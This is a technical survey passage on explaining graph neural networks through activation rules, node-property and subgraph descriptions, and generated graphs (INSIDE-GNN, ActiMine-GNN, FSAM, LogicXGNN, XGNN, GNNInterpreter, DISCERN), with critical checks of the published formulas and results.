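INSIDE-GNN can return up to 60 rules per network, because there are three layers, two classes and at most ten rules for each combination of layer and class. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues ran it on six datasets, including two collections of protein graphs, DD and Proteins, on a machine with eight 4 GHz processor cores. In the table, the number of nodes is the number of graphs times their average size, and the last column is the total time divided by the number of rules.

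| Dataset | Nodes | Rules | Seconds in total | Seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 25,000 | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| AIDS | 31,400 | 60 | 5,160 | 86 |
| BBBP | 39,500 | 60 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Proteins | 43,400 | 29 | 8,220 | 283 |
| Mutagenicity | 131,500 | 60 | 41,940 | 699 |
| DD | 313,000 | 47 | 212,400 | 4,519 |

The search took three minutes for BA-2Motifs and about two and a half days for DD. It runs only once per network, and afterwards explaining a single graph takes between 8 and 84 milliseconds. The number of nodes does not fully explain the differences in search time. Finding a rule for AIDS took almost ten times as long as finding one for BA-2Motifs, with only a quarter more nodes, so the time probably depends heavily on how many branches the program can abandon. The networks used by Xuanyuan and colleagues have 64 units per layer, which would allow about 18 billion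 billion sets, and it is hard to tell from the published times how long the search would take on them.

One six-unit rule for the house class in BA-2Motifs holds in 474 graphs that the network assigns to this class and in 16 that it assigns to the other. Most rules that separated the classes this clearly came from the last layer, and scores generally rose from layer to layer. First-layer rules usually held at more nodes per graph, perhaps because they describe common features of a node's immediate surroundings.

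Other rules hold about equally often in both classes. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues keep them because they capture general properties of the graphs. The minimum score of 10 does little to exclude them, because information adds up over graphs. With classes of equal size, a two-unit rule that gives 2 bits of information per graph reaches that score if it holds in just 11 more graphs of one class than of the other. In a dataset of 4,337 molecules, such a difference could easily arise by chance. For AIDS, BBBP and Mutagenicity, the searches found the full 60 rules, so the limit of ten per search determined the number of rules.

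### What a rule cannot express

An activation rule can require units to be active but cannot require any to be inactive. In IMDB-Binary, for example, Xuanyuan and colleagues' unit 21 is active and unit 12 is inactive for actors with six or seven collaborators, but this combination cannot be written as an activation rule.

Rules also leave out the sizes of activations and how many nodes activate each rule, although both can affect the network's output. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that the number of times a rule occurs may separate the classes even when its presence does not.

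All the units in a rule must be active at the same node and belong to the same layer. A rule therefore cannot combine a unit at one atom with a unit at its neighbour, or a first-layer unit with a third-layer unit, unless a later unit happens to compute that combination. The score subtracts one class's term from the other's, so it would need a different form for a network with three or more classes.

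### Approximate search with inactive units

Kamal and colleagues consider the exhaustive search too slow for large collections of graphs and propose two approximate searches. Both also let a rule require a unit to be inactive. This would cover the actors with six or seven collaborators, but it increases the number of possible rules to about 3.5 billion for 20 units, because each unit can be active, inactive or unrestricted.

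The program can search for rules with either beam search or Monte Carlo tree search. The beam search, which Xuanyuan and colleagues also use for formulas, here has a width of 20 and allows at most nine conditions per rule. Monte Carlo tree search starts from a partial rule, fills in the remaining units at random and scores the result. It then credits the score to the partial rules that led there, so that promising ones get more attempts, while rarely tried ones still get some. It makes up to 100,000 attempts for each rule. After either search, the program updates the background model as in INSIDE-GNN. Neither search is sure to find the best rule, but an approximate search may be good enough when the score itself depends on arbitrary settings such as 0.6 per unit.

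### ActiMine-GNN

Raj and Mileo's *ActiMine-GNN*, presented at a workshop in 2025 and published in 2026, replaces the repeated search with standard data-mining tools. Like INSIDE-GNN, it starts from an activation matrix, but each unit can have its own activation threshold, chosen on validation data. It treats each node as a shopping basket and the node's active units as the items in it, then looks for sets of units that often appear together.

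It finds these sets with an algorithm called FP-growth. The algorithm orders the units in each basket from most to least frequent, then merges baskets that begin the same way into a tree. In the toy data, unit 5 is the most frequent, followed by units 3 and 6, which tie. If unit 3 is placed before unit 6, 10 of the 21 baskets begin with 5 and 3, and the tree stores this beginning once, with a count of 10. The algorithm then reads the frequent sets from the tree without testing every possible set against the data.

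Raj and Mileo keep only closed sets. A set is closed if adding any other unit would reduce the number of nodes where all its units are active. They discard {3} because unit 5 is active wherever unit 3 is. They keep {1} because no other unit is active at all five nodes where unit 1 is. INSIDE-GNN extends {1} to {1,6} because it only requires the larger set to be active in the same graphs, not necessarily at the same nodes.

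For each layer, they try minimum frequencies from 1% to 10% of all nodes and choose the highest that still leaves 100 sets. They then rank the sets by confidence and lift. Confidence is the share of graphs containing the set that belong to class $c$, and lift is confidence divided by class $c$'s share of all graphs. In the toy data, {1,6} has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2, because both graphs that contain it belong to class 1, which makes up half of the data.

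The sets {1}, {1,2,6} and {1,3,5} get the same values, although the last two occur in only one graph each. INSIDE-GNN would choose {1,6} first and then score sets that overlap with it lower. ActiMine-GNN limits repetition mainly by removing sets that are not closed, but all four of these sets remain if the minimum frequency is low enough. Raj and Mileo mention an optional step that filters the sets further with a maximum-entropy background model.

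A minimum frequency over nodes can also exclude useful groups of units. If a group is active at only one atom per molecule in a third of all molecules, and molecules have 30 atoms on average, the group is active at about 1.1% of atoms. It would meet the lowest minimum frequency but none of the others. INSIDE-GNN has no such limit, because it adds up information over graphs and counts only one node in each.

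Finally, the method trains a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The input for each graph is the share of its nodes at which each set is active, and each test compares one share with a threshold. The tree applies at most four tests before it assigns a class, and each path through it is a rule. One layer-2 rule for the ring class in BA-2Motifs requires at least one node where set 13 is active and at least one where set 27 is active. Raj and Mileo describe this rule's conditions as counts of nodes instead of shares. Across three datasets, they report between 8 and 15 rules per layer, out of a maximum of 16 for a tree of this depth.

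Unlike INSIDE-GNN's rules, these rules can depend on how often a set occurs, require that it is rare or absent in a graph, and combine sets that are active at different nodes. They still cannot require a unit to be inactive at a particular node. According to Raj and Mileo, the method also extends to several classes, and one tree can combine sets from all layers, but their experiments cover only two-class problems.

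As written, their formulas for confidence and for training the tree use each graph's dataset label, not the network's prediction. The two differ for about a fifth of the test molecules in BBBP, where the network's accuracy is 78.7%. A tree trained on the labels would therefore partly describe the data instead of the network. Using the network's predictions instead, as INSIDE-GNN does, would avoid this.

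Raj and Mileo expect their method to scale better than INSIDE-GNN. This is plausible because FP-growth runs once per layer, whereas INSIDE-GNN starts a new search for every rule. However, they report no running times, so their results don't show which method is faster.

### A graph of units

ActiMine-GNN builds on the same researchers' earlier method, Functional Semantic Activation Mapping (FSAM), which looks for groups of units without forming rules. *Towards Semantic Understanding of Graph Neural Network Layers Embedding* (Raj and Mileo, 2026) extends FSAM to more datasets and to networks of different depths. The networks classify the nodes of one large graph, for example sorting the papers in a citation network by topic.

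FSAM builds a graph for each layer, whose nodes are the layer's hidden units. The weight of an edge is the Spearman correlation between two units' activations. To calculate it, FSAM ranks all input nodes by each unit's activation and measures how well the two rankings agree. It then removes weak edges and applies the Louvain method, which divides a graph into communities with many strong connections within them and few between them. For each unit, FSAM also measures how much the average activation differs between input nodes that the network assigns to a given class and all other input nodes.

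Unlike the activation matrix, this procedure partly accounts for the size of activations. But a community is a looser group than an activation rule, because three units can be correlated in pairs even if all three are never active at the same node. Each unit also belongs to only one community, though it can appear in many activation rules.

Raj and Mileo link the communities to classes. In a network trained on computer-science authors, one first-layer community covered machine learning, data mining, language processing and artificial intelligence, while another covered theory, programming languages and software engineering. With a second layer, human–computer interaction joined the community that included artificial intelligence. They interpret such mergers as oversmoothing. The table shows their results for networks with one to four layers.

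| Layers | Accuracy, Amazon Photos | Correlation, Amazon Photos | Accuracy, Amazon Computers | Correlation, Amazon Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.681 | 0.89 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.650 | 0.91 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.752 | 0.88 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.917 |

In most of their discussion, the correlation is between how similar two classes look in the graph of units and how often the network confuses them. They take its rise in deeper networks as a sign that the units for different classes overlap more. That does not follow, because the correlation can rise while the overlap stays the same, if the remaining mistakes are more concentrated in the similar classes. A high correlation would then mean that FSAM predicts the network's mistakes well.

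They also argue that FSAM can reveal networks that make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Their example is the four-layer network for Amazon Computers, whose accuracy they say recovers to 89% while its units overlap strongly. But their results table gives this network an accuracy of 86%, the lowest of the four. If the table is correct, the accuracy did not recover and the example does not support the argument.

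### Adding the shape of the neighbourhood

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns of active units with the shape of a node's surroundings. It first trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from its pooled last-layer vectors. The tree selects a few informative units and a threshold for each. Geng and colleagues find that a few units are often enough to come close to the original network's accuracy, so their method can ignore the rest of the layer.

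The program then applies the same thresholds to the selected units' values at every node and records which units are above their thresholds, giving each node an on–off pattern. With average pooling, if a unit's average over a graph is above its threshold, its value must be above the threshold at one or more nodes, but this can also happen in a graph with a lower average. The program also computes a code for the shape of each node's ego-graph, ignoring node labels. Each combination of a shape and an on–off pattern becomes a predicate, a statement that is true of a graph if at least one node has that combination. A second decision tree turns the predicates into rules for each class.

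In Geng and colleagues' small example, a one-layer network with two units classifies five graphs. The first tree selects one unit with a threshold of 0.18, which leads to six predicates. The second tree uses only one of these predicates. It assigns a graph to class 1 if some node has two neighbours and an activation of at least 0.18, and to class 0 otherwise. The two-neighbour condition alone would give the same classification, because every node with two neighbours in these graphs also meets the threshold.

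The on–off pattern can include inactive units, and the rules can require that no node in a graph matches a predicate. But each predicate applies only to one exact shape. If the same units respond to nitrogen in many different surroundings, the method splits that response into many predicates, whereas INSIDE-GNN could describe it with one rule.

Geng and colleagues argue that their shape codes capture the same differences as a standard graph network. But each code describes the whole ego-graph, including edges between a node's neighbours. For a one-layer network, the codes therefore differ between two triangles and a ring of six nodes, so a rule based on them could separate graphs that the network must put in the same class.

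## Describing an activation rule with node properties and subgraphs from the data

INSIDE-GNN can find that units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are active together in nearly all the house graphs of BA-2Motifs, but a reader can't interpret a list of unit numbers. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore add a second step, which searches for a description that fits the nodes that activate a rule better than it fits other nodes. The description is either a set of conditions on a node's numerical properties or a small subgraph.

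### Conditions on a node's properties

A program first computes four properties of every node: its degree, the number of triangles it belongs to, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined) and its betweenness (the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it). A unit also depends on a node's surroundings, so the program adds the sum and the mean of each property over the neighbourhood. The published values fit only if the sum includes the node's own value and the mean is that sum divided by the number of neighbours.

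A description is a list of intervals, such as "degree 2 and no triangles". To find the best one, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use standard software for subgroup discovery, the search for conditions that single out a target group. They score each candidate by weighted relative accuracy, or WRAcc, a measure from *Rule Evaluation Measures* by Lavrač, Flach and Zupan (1999). If $p$ is the share of nodes that activate the rule, $q$ the share that fit the description and $r$ the share that do both, then

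$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = q\left(\frac{r}{q} - p\right) = r - pq$$

The fraction $r/q$ is the share of the described nodes that activate the rule. Subtracting $p$ gives the improvement over picking nodes at random, and multiplying by $q$ gives more weight to descriptions that fit many nodes. For example, if 50% of all nodes activate the rule, and a description fits 40% of all nodes, 90% of which activate the rule, the score is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16.

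### The range of the score

The overlap $r$ cannot be larger than $p$ or $q$. If $q$ is at most $p$, the score is at most $q - pq = q(1-p)$, which is at most $p(1-p)$. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the score is at most $p(1-q)$, which is below $p(1-p)$. The maximum score is therefore $p(1-p)$, and a description reaches it only if it fits exactly the nodes that activate the rule. This maximum is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half.

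Negating a description reverses the sign of its score. The negated description fits a share $1-q$ of the nodes and overlaps with the rule on a share $p-r$, so its score is $p - r - p(1-q) = -(r - pq)$. Since no score can be above 0.25, none can be below −0.25. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give the range as −1 to 0.25, which makes middling scores look better than they are. A score of 0.1 is 88% of the way up their scale but 70% of the way up the correct one, where the midpoint, 0, means no better than chance.

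If half the nodes activate the rule, the score also gives the share of nodes that the description misclassifies, which is $0.5 - 2 \times \mathrm{WRAcc}$. A score of 0.24 means 2% errors, and a score of 0.1 means 30%.

How good a score is depends on $p$. If a rule is active at 4% of nodes, even a perfect description scores only about 0.04. The house rule holds in 490 graphs, and a house has only two floor nodes, so the floor nodes where the rule is active make up at most 4% of the dataset's 25,000 nodes. The rule's published score of 0.24 is possible only if it was active at 40–60% of the nodes in the comparison, so the comparison must have used a roughly balanced selection of nodes.

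Balancing can hide false matches. Suppose a description fits every node that activates a rule and 4% of the other nodes. It scores 0.24 in a balanced selection. But in a full dataset where 4% of nodes activate the rule, almost half the nodes that fit the description would not activate the rule.

### Houses and rings

The table lists seven of the 15 descriptions that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report for BA-2Motifs. "No triangle nearby" means neither the node nor any of its neighbours belongs to a triangle.

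| Layer | Class of the rule | Description of the nodes | WRAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ring | Degree 3 | 0.248 |
| 2 | House | Degree 2, no triangle nearby | 0.207 |
| 3 | House | Degree 2, in no triangle, one neighbour in a triangle | 0.240 |
| 3 | House | Degree 2, in no triangle, own and neighbours' degrees add up to 7 | 0.224 |
| 3 | Ring | Degree 2, no triangle nearby, own and neighbours' degrees add up to 7 | 0.114 |
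| 3 | Ring | Betweenness of 0.076, neighbourhood sum of 0.37–0.39 | 0.209 |
| 3 | Ring | Degree 3, betweenness of 0.29–0.30, no triangle nearby | 0.147 |

The description with a score of 0.240 is for the six-unit house rule. It picks out a node on the floor of the house, which has one neighbour on the floor and one at the base of the roof. Only the roof forms a triangle. Three other third-layer rules for the house class have almost the same description.

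The strongest rule for the ring class has ten units and holds in 506 graphs that the network assigns to this class and 137 that it assigns to the other. (Another version of the paper gives 137 for both, probably by mistake.) Its nodes have no triangle nearby and a degree sum of 7, which fits the two ring nodes next to the one that connects the ring to the rest of the graph. Each of these two nodes has degree 2 and neighbours of degrees 2 and 3.

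The house description with a score of 0.224 omits triangles among the neighbours, so it also fits these two ring nodes. Despite its high score, it therefore cannot explain how the network distinguishes houses from rings.

Other descriptions are accurate but too general to explain a class. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that having degree 2 and no triangle nearby is not specific to houses, although the rule it describes belongs to the house class. The description with the best score in the table, "degree 3", has the same problem. Every house attached to a graph contains at least one node of degree 3, so the description fits the rule's nodes almost perfectly, but it doesn't show why the rule should count as evidence for a ring.

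### Properties the network cannot compute

A good description can also include properties that the units do not detect. The betweenness of 0.076 is 21/276, where 276 is the number of pairs of other nodes that a node can lie between in a graph of 25 nodes. A ring node next to the connecting node lies on the shortest paths from the next ring node to the connecting node and to the 20 nodes outside the ring, which makes 21 pairs. If the graph had ten more nodes far from the ring, the betweenness would fall to 31/561, or 0.055, but no third-layer unit at the ring node would change, because the new nodes would all be outside its reach. The description identifies the right nodes only because all the graphs have the same size.

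The triangle in the house description has a similar problem. Suppose we take two copies of a house graph, remove the edge between the roof tip and the same corner below it in each, and then join each tip to the corner that lost its edge in the other copy. The two roof triangles become a ring of six nodes. Every layer's activations stay the same, for the same reason as with the ring of six and the two triangles, so the rule is still active at the same floor nodes even though none of their neighbours is in a triangle any more. The units must be responding to something that accompanies the triangle in this dataset, such as the degrees of the nodes around the floor.

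### Mining subgraphs

The numerical properties do not depend on node labels, so they cannot describe a condition such as "next to a nitrogen". For molecules, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues search for a subgraph that is common around the atoms that activate a rule and rare elsewhere. The positive examples are the ego-graphs of these atoms, with a radius equal to the layer number, so that a description cannot include atoms too far away to affect the units. The negative examples are whole molecules in which no atom activates the rule.

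This comparison shows which molecules activate a rule but not which of their atoms do, because inactive atoms in the same molecule are never used as negative examples. It is also uneven, because a fragment has more places to occur in a whole molecule than in a small ego-graph. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by using the ego-graphs of atoms that do not activate the rule as negative examples.

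The search uses gSpan, an existing algorithm that starts with single bonds and adds one bond at a time. gSpan is usually used to find frequent fragments. In that task, it can stop extending a fragment once it becomes too rare, because a larger fragment never occurs in more molecules than the smaller fragments inside it. WRAcc, however, can increase as a fragment grows. For example, a carbon–nitrogen bond might be equally common in both groups and score 0, while the same bond with two oxygens on the nitrogen occurs only in the positive examples and scores highly.

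The program therefore needs an upper limit on what any extension of a fragment can score. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ now be shares of the examples, and let $m$ be the smallest share in which a fragment must occur. The limit is

$$\min\left(q\,(1 - \max(m, p)),\; r - mp\right)$$

When $p$ is at least $m$, the first term is the score the fragment would have if every example that contains it were positive. The second term covers the case where the fragment keeps all its positive examples while its total falls to the minimum. Both are valid, but a simpler limit, $r(1-p)$, is often much lower. It is valid because an extension can at best keep all the positive examples and lose all the negative ones. If half the examples are positive and a fragment occurs in 60% of the positive and 40% of the negative ones, the published limit is 0.25 and the simpler one is 0.15. Using the simpler limit as well would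 speed up the search without changing the result.

### Fragments for Mutagenicity

For each rule in AIDS, BBBP and Mutagenicity, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues keep the subgraph with the highest WRAcc among those that occur in at least ten examples. For Mutagenicity, they display the subgraphs that score above 0.1. Several are toxicophores (fragments that chemists associate with toxicity) or parts of toxicophores. A nitrogen with two hydrogens is part of an aromatic amine, and a nitrogen with two oxygens is part of an aromatic nitro group. A fragment of six carbons belongs to a bay region or K-region, which are parts of molecules made of fused carbon rings.

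These matches make the rules plausible, but the chemical names are more specific than the fragments. A nitrogen with two oxygens also occurs in nitro groups that are not attached to an aromatic ring. A first-layer unit at the nitrogen could not distinguish these from aromatic nitro groups, because the ring extends beyond the unit's receptive field. Six connected carbons can occur in almost any large organic molecule.

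The scores are also modest. The follow-up shows two rules closely tied to mutagenicity, and their best subgraphs score 0.12 and 0.14. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, these subgraphs would misclassify 26% and 22% of the examples. With 20% positive examples, the highest possible score would be 0.16, so 0.14 would be a good result. Dividing each score by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive examples, would make the rules comparable.

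For some rules, even the best subgraph is not distinctive. One such subgraph, a carbon bonded to two other carbons and a hydrogen, scores below 0.1 and occurs in 21,100 ego-graphs, about one for every six atoms in the dataset.

Several rules also lead to the same subgraph, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose three possible explanations. The network may contain redundant units, as research on compressing neural networks suggests. The rules may respond to the same fragment from different atoms, for example one at the carbon and one at the nitrogen of a carbon–nitrogen bond. Or subgraphs may be too crude to express how the rules differ.

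The activation matrix could help decide between these explanations. If two rules are active at the same atoms, they are probably redundant. If they are active at neighbouring atoms, they probably describe the same fragment from different positions. Marking the atom where the rule is active in each subgraph would distinguish these two cases. If the rules are active in different molecules, the shared subgraph must omit something that distinguishes them.

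### Whether the description activates the rule

A subgraph that occurs around every atom where a rule is active may not activate the rule on its own. Unit B, the example unit with weights of 0.5 for carbon and −1 for nitrogen, is on at the nitrogen in the chain carbon–nitrogen–carbon. Suppose the positive examples are such chains and the negative ones are molecules without nitrogen. The subgraph made of one carbon–nitrogen bond then gets the highest possible score, because it occurs in every positive example and no negative one. But this description omits the second carbon, which the unit needs to turn on. In a molecule that consists only of this bond, unit B has a value of −0.25 before ReLU at both atoms, so it is off.

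INSIDE-GNN would not detect this mistake, because it fits the description to the supporting nodes and never runs the resulting subgraph through the network. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend querying the network at this stage. Their follow-up does so, mainly to compare mined subgraphs with graphs generated for each rule. It represents a rule as a list with 1 for each unit in the rule and 0 for the others, and measures the distance between this list and the activations that a subgraph produces.

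On Mutagenicity, the average distance was 3.90 for mined subgraphs and 4.63 for random graphs, and the mined subgraphs were also closer on AIDS, BBBP and DD. Mining failed on Proteins and BA-2Motifs because their nodes have few or no labels. The mined subgraphs are therefore better than random ones, but the distance does not show whether they activate the rules. A graph that activated no units would have a distance of $\sqrt{k}$ from a rule with $k$ units, which is less than 3.90 when $k$ is at most 15. A subgraph that strongly activates all the right units can also be far from the rule, because the list contains only 1s. Counting the subgraphs that activate every unit in their rule would show this directly.

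### Real examples as descriptions

Mining starts from ego-graphs in the dataset that all activate the rule, like the photographs that activate an image unit. It improves on showing only the nine most activating photographs because it uses all supporting nodes and compares them with negative examples, which removes features that are common everywhere. It does not remove features that usually accompany the cause, such as the branch under a bird when the unit responds to the bird.

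Kamal and colleagues describe a rule with one typical graph from the dataset. They choose the median of the graphs that activate the rule, which is the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The distance measures how much one graph's labels and connections must change to match another's. Comparing every pair takes a long time, so they also approximate the median from a varied selection of these graphs. For one Mutagenicity rule, this selection contained 1,239 of 3,490 graphs. The true median contained a nitrogen atom but the approximate one did not, so a reader's view of whether nitrogen matters would depend on which graph they saw.

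The median activates the rule, but it can include atoms unrelated to the rule. The program therefore removes one atom at a time, runs the rest through the network and keeps the version whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to the rule. For one AIDS rule, this raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms.

However, trimming can turn the rule off. Suppose a rule consists of the first three of five units, and a graph gives the activations (1, 1, 0.1, 1, 1). If removing an atom changes them to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the similarity rises from 0.61 to 0.82, but the third unit is now off, so the graph no longer activates the rule. The program could prevent this by accepting a removal only if every unit in the rule stays active.

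## Generating a graph that activates a rule

Other methods build a new graph instead of mining fragments from the data, and run it through the network as they build it. This makes them the closest counterpart of activation maximisation. Researchers first used them to find graphs that a network assigns to a chosen class, and later to find graphs for groups of hidden units.

### Building a graph edge by edge

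Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, look for the graph that a trained network assigns to a chosen class with the highest probability. Gradient ascent cannot add a whole bond, so they train a second network, the generator, to build the graph one edge at a time. For molecules, the generator usually starts from a single carbon atom. At each step it picks an atom in the current graph and joins it to either another atom in the graph or a new atom of some element.

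They train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for adding an edge is

$$\left(p(G) - \frac{1}{C}\right) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p(G_i) - \frac{1}{C}\right) + \lambda_2\, r$$

Here $G$ is the graph with the new edge, $p$ is the probability of the chosen class and $C$ is the number of classes. The graphs $G_i$ are the results of ten rollouts, in which the generator continues from $G$ until the graph is finished, so the reward for an edge includes its effect on later steps. The term $r$ is negative if the graph fails a validity check. The checks require at most one edge between any two nodes, no more than a fixed number of nodes and, in molecules, no more bonds on an atom than its valency allows. If the total reward is negative, the program undoes the step.

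Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN on a network that separates artificial graphs with rings from graphs without rings. Every graph generated for the first class contained a ring and none for the second did, so they concluded that the network very likely detects rings. But a connected graph has an average degree of at least 2 if it contains a ring and below 2 if it doesn't. The network receives each node's degree as input and averages over the nodes, so it could separate the classes by average degree alone. A graph consisting of a triangle and two edges, all disconnected from one another, would help distinguish the two explanations because it contains a ring but has an average degree of 1.43. XGNN cannot produce this graph because it attaches every new node to the existing graph.

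For a network trained on MUTAG, the graphs generated for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, and those for "non-mutagenic" often contained chlorine. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule they apply. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that any suitable graph generator could replace the one in XGNN.

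### Learning a distribution over graphs

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) returns to gradient ascent, but applies it to probabilities. It fixes the number of nodes and learns a probability for every possible edge and for every possible label of each node. To make the probabilities trainable, it uses the same kind of random edge weights as PGExplainer, most of which are close to 0 or 1. At the end, it samples a graph from the learned probabilities, with each edge either present or absent.

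The random weights help with the problem of fractional bonds. Unit F, which is active only at such bonds, is off for nearly all the sampled weights, so its average activation stays near 0 whatever the probability. However, in one passage Wang and Shen describe multiplying each message by the probability itself, which would bring the problem back.

The program maximises

$$s_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\mathbf{g}, \bar{\mathbf{g}}_c\right)$$

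where $s_c$ is the class score before the network converts it to a probability, $\mathbf{g}$ is the network's vector for the whole graph, and $\bar{\mathbf{g}}_c$ is the average of this vector over the training graphs of the class. The second term keeps the result close to real graphs without any hand-written chemical rules. Further penalties limit the graph's size and encourage its edges to connect.

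On MUTAG, 1,000 graphs per class all received a probability of 1.000, compared with averages of 0.986 and 0.991 for XGNN. Training took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN. The graph shown for "mutagenic" contained five NO₂ groups, although MUTAG molecules have only 18 atoms on average. Wang and Shen saw the same repetition in artificial graphs with coloured rings and concluded that more copies of a pattern raise the network's confidence. The number of copies in such a graph therefore depends partly on the size limit.

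The graph for "non-mutagenic" had no distinctive pattern, yet the network also gave that class a probability of 1. Wang and Shen take this as a sign that the network detects evidence of only one class and assigns the other by default. A mask would be misleading in that case, because no part of a non-mutagenic molecule would be responsible for its class.

*GIN-Graph* (2025) proposes another class-level generator, meant to be more reliable than GNNInterpreter, and a score for selecting valid explanation graphs. The "GIN" in its name stands for "generative interpretation network" and is unrelated to the GIN layer.

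### From a class to a rule

A class has one probability per graph, whereas a hidden unit has a value at every node. A generator for units must therefore choose a central node, and can limit its search to the ego-graph around it. For an activation rule, it must also combine the values of several units into one number, and these values, unlike a probability, may have no upper limit.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give another reason to generate graphs for rules. They object that XGNN assumes a single graph can explain a class, although molecules can be mutagenic for different reasons. This is a little unfair, since Yuan and colleagues show several graphs per class, with different starting atoms and sizes. But nothing in XGNN's reward makes those graphs represent different reasons, while INSIDE-GNN's rules provide up to 30 separate targets to generate graphs for in each class.

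### Measuring closeness to a rule

DISCERN, the method that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose, generates one graph for each rule. It runs a candidate graph through the network, takes the activations at the central node and replaces any value above 1 with 1. This prevents a single very active unit from dominating. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the resulting value for unit $k$, and let $a_k$ be 1 if the unit belongs to the rule and 0 otherwise. DISCERN can measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

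$$\frac{\sum_k a_k \epsilon_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}}$$

or by what Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call cross-entropy,

$$\sum_k a_k \log \epsilon_k$$

The table compares these measures for a rule made up of the first two units in a layer of five. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the activations and the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use this distance to evaluate the results.

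| Activations at the central node | Rule active? | Cosine | Cross-entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | 1 | −4.61 | 1.27 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Yes | 0.63 | 0 | 1.73 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | No | 0.71 | −∞ | 1 |

Cosine penalises active units that are not in the rule. Cross-entropy does not, which matches the definition of a rule, since that only requires the rule's own units to be active. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write in the journal version that their measures penalise such units, but their cross-entropy formula does not. However, cosine can rank a graph that does not activate the rule above one that does, as in the last two rows. This cannot happen with cross-entropy, because a single inactive unit from the rule lowers it to minus infinity, or to a very low number if the program replaces 0 with a small value.

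The journal version adds relative cross-entropy, which is the graph's cross-entropy for the target rule minus its highest cross-entropy for any other rule. Units outside the target rule then lower a graph's score only if they help it match another rule. The comparison favors shorter rules, because each additional unit can only lower the cross-entropy. If all units have a value of 0.5, a rule with two units gets −1.39 and one with six gets −4.16. If a shorter rule contains only units from the target rule, no graph can score above zero.

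### Keeping the graph realistic

A graph can match a rule well without resembling any molecule, so DISCERN adds a realism score:

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v) \in E} \log P_{uv} + \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \log D_v$$

$P_{uv}$ is the probability of an edge between two atoms of these elements in the dataset, and $D_v$ reflects how common the atom's number of bonds is for its element. The program raises $D_v$ for atoms with few bonds, because a fragment lacks some of the bonds its atoms would have in a whole molecule. The conference version describes only the part about pairs of elements.

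Both parts evaluate one bond or one atom at a time. Five carbons all bonded to each other would score well, because carbon–carbon bonds and carbons with four bonds are both common. The graph would also pass XGNN's valency check, although no such molecule is known.

The final score is $\beta$ times the closeness plus $1-\beta$ times the realism score, with $\beta$ set to 0.5. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that the graphs become more realistic as $\beta$ increases. But a higher $\beta$ gives realism less weight in the formula, so either the formula or the plot probably has the two weights reversed.

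The published example scores do not fit the formula either. Realism and cross-entropy are sums of logarithms of numbers no greater than 1, so neither can be above 0. The final score should then be at most 0 with cross-entropy and at most 0.5 with cosine, but the examples score between 1.46 and 1.84. The program must calculate at least one part of the score differently.

### The search

DISCERN finds its graphs by Monte Carlo tree search. Each point in the search tree is an ego-graph, and each branch below it adds one edge, either between two existing atoms or to a new atom. The program repeats four steps:

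1. It follows the most promising branches down to a graph that it has not yet extended.
2. If it has tried this graph before, it creates all the permitted one-edge extensions and moves to the first of them.
3. It adds random permitted edges until the graph reaches a limit, then calculates the score.
4. It credits this score to every graph on the path back to the start, and saves the result if it is the best so far.

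The most promising branch is the one with the highest value of a formula called UCB1:

$$\frac{M}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

$M$ is the total score credited to the branch, $n$ is the number of attempts that went through it, $N$ is the number that went through the graph above it, and $c$ is 0.5. Suppose one branch averages 0.6 after ten attempts and another averages 0.5 after two. Their UCB1 values are 0.85 and 1.06, so the program tries the second branch, about which it has less information.

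This balance works better with cosine than with cross-entropy. In a search of 5,000 attempts, the second term of UCB1 cannot exceed 1.5 for a branch that the program has tried, whereas cross-entropy can differ by tens between two graphs. With cross-entropy, a single bad random completion could therefore stop the program from returning to a good branch for the rest of the search.

The graph grows outwards from its centre. Once it has atoms at distance $r$, a new atom can attach only to an atom at distance $r-1$ or more, and a new bond between existing atoms must include at least one at distance $r$. No new bond may shorten an atom's path to the centre. These restrictions reduce the number of branches and the number of orders in which the program can build the same graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also intend them to leave the centre's value in layer $r-1$ unchanged. In a GCN this is only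 approximately true, because a new atom changes the degree of the atom it attaches to.

A random completion ends when the graph extends beyond the reach of the rule's layer, has more than ten edges or has more than six atoms. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues state the first limit as a limit on the graph's diameter, but presumably mean its radius. A nitrogen with two oxygens has a diameter of 2, so the limit, taken literally, would exclude it for first-layer rules.

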